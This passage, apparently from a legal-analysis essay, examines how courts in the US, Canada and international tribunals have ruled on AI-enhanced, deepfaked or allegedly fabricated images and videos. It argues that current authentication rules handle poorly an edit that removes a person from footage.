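An independent laboratory could test how well manufacturers' checks catch photographs of screens by displaying edited pictures on many kinds of screen and photographing them with each signing camera. If none of 300 attempts passed a manufacturer's checks, the true pass rate for attempts of that kind would probably be below 1%. The laboratory should include skilled attackers, because casual attempts would test the checks only weakly.

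Researchers can measure how quickly C2PA recovers from a known fault like Nikon's, though nobody can predict how many such faults remain undiscovered. They could regularly run a collection of files signed with revoked certificates through the main checking tools. The time until every tool rejects a compromised key would be a much better guide to C2PA's security than the number of companies that have joined it.

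## How courts have ruled on altered and disputed images

Judges decide disputes over images on the proof the parties bring. In the best-known rulings on AI so far, courts relied on witnesses, experts and the history of the file, and none relied on a camera's signature. In most of these cases, a party had openly used AI on an exhibit or had called genuine footage fake without evidence. A removal edit is different because the party offering the image presents it as an untouched recording, and the other side may have no reason to question it.

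### Enhanced video in a murder trial

In *State v. Puloka*, Washington prosecutors charged a man over a nightclub shooting that killed three people. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of blurry video of it on an iPhone. According to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*, the defence hired an expert to sharpen the video with two commercial programs, Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro. The defence disclosed the edits and asked the court to admit the sharpened video.

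On 29 March 2024 the judge refused to admit the AI-enhanced video. He applied the Frye test, which requires a scientific method to be generally accepted among experts in the field. According to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, he decided that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted Topaz, although filmmakers use it widely. The video also failed to meet the state's rules on reliability and unfair prejudice. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) quotes the judge's objection that the program used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) reports that he also expected a time-consuming "trial within a trial" about how the program worked.

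The law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks the judge may have set too strict a test by applying several standards at once. But the bystander's own video still existed, so excluding the sharpened version did not remove the only record of the shooting.

The judge's reasoning would apply at least as well to a removal edit, since the model generates the entire patch of wall that replaces an officer. But the defence in *Puloka* told the court which programs its expert had used. Someone who erased an officer to protect him would not disclose the edit, and the judge would not know there was a method to examine. *Puloka* is also a trial court's decision, so it does not bind other courts.

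An earlier dispute, at Kyle Rittenhouse's 2021 trial in Wisconsin, concerned a much simpler alteration. Prosecutors wanted to zoom in on a drone video that they said showed him raising his rifle. The defence objected that Apple's pinch-to-zoom function might create new pixels. According to Quinn Emanuel, the judge admitted to knowing very little about the subject and gave the prosecutors minutes to find an expert, but they could not find one.

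Both sides were partly right. Zooming doesn't change the stored file, but the enlarged picture on the screen does contain pixels that the software calculated. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 120, ordinary software might put a 110 between them, which smooths an edge without adding an object. A generative program can fill the same space with whatever its training makes likely, including a rifle barrel or a bare patch of wall.

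In *State v. Horcasitas*, an Arizona appeals court ordered a new sentencing because the judge had relied on a video of the dead victim speaking that was openly acknowledged to be AI-generated (Gault, 2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*).

### Fabricated testimony in California

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* involved something closer to deliberate deception. The plaintiffs gave a California trial court screenshots, audio and video testimony, and the court suspected that some of it was AI-generated or AI-altered. One reason, according to *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (Mach, 2026), was that the people in the videos spoke and moved their faces with little expression. The court dismissed the case in 2025.

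The judge noticed the problem by looking at the videos. Emily Hazlett, a Canadian litigator, told Mach that visual inspection will stop working once the technology no longer leaves visible signs. Removal edits are already hard to catch this way, because erasing a man from a yard leaves no stiff face to arouse suspicion.

Dismissal was also appropriate because the plaintiffs themselves had submitted the material. A prosecutor who unknowingly offers a brigade's edited video has done nothing wrong, and dismissing her case would reward the brigade for editing it. Excluding the video, or admitting it only as proof of what the brigade posted, would make more sense.

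### Claims of fakery without evidence

On 9 October 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court decided *State v. Amyda*, in which a defendant suggested that a genuine-looking video might be a deepfake. A woman had received the video, which showed someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand. Police never found the device that recorded it and could not establish the file's history.

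The defence argued that prosecutors needed a witness who had seen the abuse or could explain how the recording was made. It also objected to the use of a copy because AI can now produce convincing fakes. Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the court found the victim's detailed recognition of the room, the clothes and the hand enough to authenticate the video. The court also noted that Iowa's rules generally allow copies unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. The defence had offered only publicity about deepfakes in general, with no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

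The decision protects a victim who has a genuine recording but no device, metadata or second witness. WITNESS fears that courts will turn such people away, but in this case a state's highest court did not.

The same reasoning gives little protection against removal edits, because a witness can only recognise what is still in the picture. Suppose a survivor of the killings in the yard was blindfolded until the officer had left. She could truthfully identify the wall, the gate and two of the soldiers in the edited video, and under *Amyda* her testimony would probably authenticate it.

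Iowa's courts have been lenient about copies and alterations in other cases too. In *State v. Talley*, the defendant wanted the Iowa Court of Appeals (2024) to apply a detailed technical test for altered recordings from a 1974 federal decision. The judges kept to Iowa's usual test, which is whether the recording is accurate and trustworthy, and noted that the bar for showing this is low.

In *State v. Manning* (2025), the jury saw a store's security video only in an arresting officer's body-camera recording. An appeals court ordered a new trial because no witness had properly authenticated the officer's recording. The Iowa Supreme Court unanimously reinstated the conviction, according to Iowa Appeals, a website about the state's appeals courts.

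A recording of a recording may be adequate if nobody tampered with the original, but if somebody did, the copy lacks much of what an examiner would use to detect it. The copy has the second camera's noise pattern and compression, and its metadata describes the second recording. A court that accepts such a copy should at least ask what happened to the original file.

Canadian judges have dealt with deepfake claims in a similar way. The defendant in *R. v. Medow* faced charges that included impersonating a police officer and assaulting one during a traffic stop. The officer's body camera and a camera in his car recorded the encounter. According to CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026), the defendant suggested that police had conspired to frame him by altering or faking the footage.

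Justice Brock Jones accepted that realistic deepfakes are widespread and can be highly deceptive, but he declined to infer that anyone had altered this footage to incriminate the defendant. *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* (Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson, 2026) quotes him as adding that courts must not let the hearing on whether digital evidence is authentic become "meaningless".

Two cameras make an edit harder, but in *Medow* both belonged to the police, whom the defendant was accusing. Footage from a bystander's phone would have been much better corroboration.

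Another Ontario judge, in *R. v. Cheng* (2025), agreed that the possibility of manipulated electronic records is a reason to consider carefully how much weight exhibits deserve. This approach is cautious but gives little practical guidance. If the possibility of editing lowers the weight of every image equally, it does not help a judge decide which images to distrust.

Ontario's appeal court had gone further in 2021, when Justice Nordheimer suggested in *R. v. Aslami* that some kinds of digital evidence may need an expert to authenticate them, since there are "too many ways" to make such evidence look like something it is not. An expert could help with a removal edit, particularly if investigators had seized the phone. But many human rights groups could not afford an expert if courts required one for every video.

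### When an alteration matters

In *R. v. Bulldog* (2015), the Alberta Court of Appeal considered whether prosecutors must prove that a video has not been altered. The defendants relied on an earlier Supreme Court ruling that a videotape becomes admissible once someone shows that it is unaltered and depicts the crime scene. The judges replied that this was one way to get a video admitted, but not the only one. Revue de droit criminel's *Une modification qui rehausse la qualité d’une preuve audiovisuelle* (2025) reproduces their reasoning.

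The judges compared a video with a pistol that a prosecutor offers as evidence. The prosecutor usually claims that the pistol is the murder weapon, so she has to show that nobody swapped or changed it. Because a video is offered as an accurate representation of an event, the court has to decide how accurate it is, and some alterations, such as brightening a dark scene, may even improve the representation. The judges warned that a strict rule against alteration could exclude almost any DVD that somebody had left beside a computer.

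They preferred a test of "substantial accuracy". They cited an earlier British Columbia decision, *R. v. Crawford*, which drew the line at changes that are large enough to mislead or that materially distort the image.

This test suits removal edits well because it depends on how a change affects the meaning of an image, not on how many pixels it alters. Erasing the officer might alter only 2% of each frame, but the video would be badly misleading about who was in the yard. If the only question at trial were whether soldiers burned a house, the same video might still be a substantially accurate record of the fire. A judge therefore has to know what a party wants to prove with an image before deciding whether an edit matters.

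The Alberta judges also discussed *Penney*, a Newfoundland and Labrador case about a man accused of failing to kill a seal quickly. The court in that case excluded a video because the person filming had been selective and the recording had no time stamp. *Penney* is probably the closest of these cases to a removal edit, since the problem was what the video left out. But the gap in *Penney* was obvious, because the charge concerned how long the killing took and anyone could see that the video did not establish this. When an edit replaces an officer with a stretch of wall, the image still looks complete.

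### Canada's guidance for judges

On 20 October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, published guidance on evaluating digital images and recordings. According to Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, it includes checklists for evidence that may have been made or altered with AI. The guidance is not binding and creates no new law. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes it in detail from a lawyer's point of view.

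The Council's position on false denials is close to the one in *Amyda*. A party who calls a video fake should point to something about that video, such as an unexplained edit, a gap in the file's history, a missing original or someone's motive to fabricate it. These signs also fit much genuine war footage, as do those on the similar list Capra proposed for draft Rule 901(c).

The Council also tells judges to separate a challenge to the file from a challenge to what it shows. Logs and metadata can help prove that nobody changed a file after someone saved it, but not that its content was genuine to begin with. The archive's hash of the brigade's video, for example, addresses only the first kind of challenge.

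This distinction matters in Canada because the Canada Evidence Act presumes that an electronic document is sound if the system that recorded or stored it was working properly. Kelly Friedman, a litigator who specialises in digital evidence, told Mach that many deepfakes could easily satisfy that presumption. A removal edit could as well, since a working server stores an edited video just as accurately as a genuine one. The party offering the document must also show that it is what it purports to be, but Merminod and colleagues describe this as an easy standard to meet. The Council warns judges not to treat the routine use of a system as proof that its contents are authentic.

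It also suggests that judges ask who is vouching for an image and listen for statements such as "I received this video from another person", which establish that a witness has a file but not that anyone can confirm what it shows. The Council says that an image may still be admissible without such confirmation, though it may carry less weight.

Most human rights archives will often be in this position. An archivist can describe how she downloaded the brigade's video and what has happened to it since, but she was not in the yard when it was filmed. A court therefore has good reason to look for the person who filmed it or for a second recording, but it would be unfair to treat the archivist's honest answer as a sign that something is wrong with the file.

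If a party admits using AI on an image, the Council wants judges to examine the method much as they would an expert's, asking whether specialists accept it, whether anyone has tested it and how often it makes mistakes. For an enhanced image, they should also ask for the original and find out whether the program only made existing details clearer or filled in missing information. The sharpened picture of the Minneapolis shooting would quickly fail this check because the program had deleted an officer's head from the image.

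The Council expects judges to rely on existing penalties, such as contempt of court and charges of perjury or obstruction, when a party conceals the use of AI. It also cautions them against judging authenticity by eye, because the flaws that reveal today's fakes may disappear. It considers commercial detectors useful for screening but not reliable enough to settle whether an image is genuine, and wants an expert to explain the method and error rates behind any result.

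A Canadian team is trying to build a better detector for courts. Its system combines several algorithms, which vote on whether something is AI-generated, according to Maura Grossman, who co-wrote a rival to the draft American rule. She said she had tried it twice in real situations, and both times the algorithms' results did not agree enough to be helpful (Loriggio, 2026, *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'*).

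Two attempts are far too few to judge the system, but voting may be a poor way to find removals. Most whole-picture detectors miss spliced edits that the localization tool CAT-Net finds easily, so four of them could outvote CAT-Net when only CAT-Net was right. A system that reported which kind of tool flagged an edit, and where in the picture, would be more useful to an examiner than a majority verdict.

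Ontario may also soon have binding rules on AI-generated evidence in civil cases. In *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, Wilbur (2026) reported on 3 November that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text that month. According to Mach, no Canadian court had yet published a ruling on an attempt to use deepfake evidence in a civil case.

### International courts and sharpened satellite images

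International judges admit most relevant material and then decide how much weight to give it. They have relied on aerial and satellite images for decades. In *From Space to the Courtroom*, Faliq traces the first reported use of satellite data in an international criminal court to the Srebrenica cases against the Bosnian Serb generals Radislav Krstić and Ratko Mladić. Faliq is a legal fellow at the Fénix Foundation, a Dutch organisation that applies technology to international justice.

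The Leiden Guidelines, which advise lawyers on submitting digital evidence to international criminal courts, draw on such cases. Under guideline C6, a satellite image counts as authentic and reliable if an expert or witness corroborates it. Under C5, manipulation does not necessarily make an image inadmissible, and a lack of information about how it was made does not automatically reduce its weight.

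These principles made sense when the typical manipulation was an arrow or a label that anyone could see, but they are riskier now. A villager who remembers twenty houses can honestly corroborate an image that shows them, even if someone has erased a row of graves behind the last house. If she never saw the graves, her testimony makes the edited image more credible.

The two ICC cases discussed at the start show that the court will act on satellite images and videos, but not how its judges would choose between two versions of the same image. Al Mahdi pleaded guilty to the attacks on the Timbuktu shrines, so the judges did not have to resolve a dispute over the satellite images. The Al-Werfalli videos supported only an arrest warrant, which requires reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime, and ICC judges issue warrants without hearing from the suspect.

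Faliq's main concern is super-resolution, the use of AI to turn a coarse satellite image into a sharper one. It is tempting for human rights groups because detailed images are expensive, and operators often require customers to buy at least 25 to 50 square kilometres at a time. For some rural areas, no detailed image exists.

The 3-metre-wide burial trench discussed earlier illustrates the difficulty. In a free satellite image, each 10-metre pixel that it crosses has a single value of 23%, the average of fresh soil at 30% and field at 20%. A program that makes the image four times sharper in each direction has to replace that single value with 16. It could produce:

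- a plain field, with all 16 new pixels at 23%
- a trench, with 5 new pixels at 30% and the other 11 at 20%

Both versions average about 23%, so both are consistent with the satellite's measurement of that pixel. The program chooses between them using the neighbouring pixels and the images in its training data. If it was trained mostly on ordinary farmland, it may well produce the plain field. This would have the same effect as a removal edit, even though nobody intended to hide anything.

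Faliq points out that training images are likely to cover some places more than others. Northern Libya's cities and oil installations, for example, appear in far more satellite images than rural South Sudan. A program trained on these images may do worst in the remote places where investigators have the fewest other sources, and Faliq warns that it could misrepresent a mass grave or miss it.

People have also used super-resolution models to remove clouds. Combining images from several dates can reveal the real ground under a cloud, though not necessarily as it looked on the day in question. A program that works from a single image has to generate the hidden ground. If a lawyer offered that image as proof that a field was empty, the part showing the field could be entirely made up.

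Faliq wants new guidelines for AI-enhanced satellite images. Until those exist, the Canadian checklist and the reasoning in *Puloka* offer a workable approach. A party should have to submit the original image alongside the sharpened one, and an analyst should be able to find the important feature in both. This works when a party relies on something the sharpened image shows, but when a party relies on an empty field, there is no feature to find, so the judges need to know whether the original was detailed enough to show a grave.

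### A removal that no witness can describe

Neither Quinn Emanuel's survey of American cases nor Merminod and colleagues' discussion of Canadian ones includes a ruling on an AI removal edit. This is weak evidence that such edits have not reached court, because a successful deepfake goes undetected, as Hazlett told Mach. A lawyer has to predict how a court would treat a removal edit from rulings on other kinds of alteration.

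If there is an unedited copy of the yard video, the courts' existing reasoning is adequate. The prosecutor can show that the edited version is materially misleading about who was present, and under the approach in *Bulldog* a judge could exclude it as evidence on that point. The prosecutor might still want the judge to admit both versions, since the attempt to hide the officer could itself be evidence of guilt.

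A survivor who remembers the officer but has no copy is in a weaker position. Her testimony still concerns this particular video, and the defence in *Amyda* had nothing that specific. A judge could reasonably find that her testimony raises a genuine question about the original and ask the officer's lawyer to produce it or explain where it went.

If nobody alive and willing to testify saw the officer, these rules give the court almost no basis for questioning the video. Nobody will object to it. A soldier can identify the yard, the metadata may be in order, and the picture contains no obvious flaw. The court treats an image as sound until someone gives it a reason for doubt, which protects genuine footage from empty accusations but also protects a well-made removal.

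The Canadian Judicial Council encourages parties to preserve files in their native format and disclose them early when they expect a dispute about authenticity. Courts could also routinely ask for the native file and the full, uncut recording whenever it matters who was present, even if neither side has complained. In Louisiana, a law that took effect in August 2025 already requires lawyers in civil cases to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. Quinn Emanuel reports that parties must also disclose evidence "altered by any means", which covers removals made by hand as well as by AI. But lawyers can't disclose an alteration that sensible enquiries fail to reveal.

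Judges can also be careful about what they infer from an image. A video of the yard may be good evidence that soldiers killed three prisoners and poor evidence that no officer was watching. If the officer was absent, the video certainly won't show him. If he was there, it may still leave him out, because of where the camera pointed, when the recording started or what somebody erased. The video should therefore change the odds that he was there as follows:

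odds after the video = odds before × chance that the video would omit him if he was there

Suppose that, based on other evidence, there is a 50% chance that he was there. The table shows how that estimate should change if he doesn't appear in a video, with and without an added hypothetical 5-percentage-point risk that somebody removed him.

| Footage | Chance of omitting him without an edit | Chance he was there, ignoring edits | Chance he was there, allowing for edits |
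|---|---|---|---|
| Phone moving around the yard | 40% | 29% | 31% |
| Fixed camera covering the whole yard | 2% | 2% | 6.5% |

The risk of an edit hardly matters for the phone video, which was never good evidence of his absence. For the fixed camera's footage, that risk more than triples the remaining chance that he was there. Courts should therefore press hardest for the native file and an independent copy when an image seems to prove that someone or something was not there.
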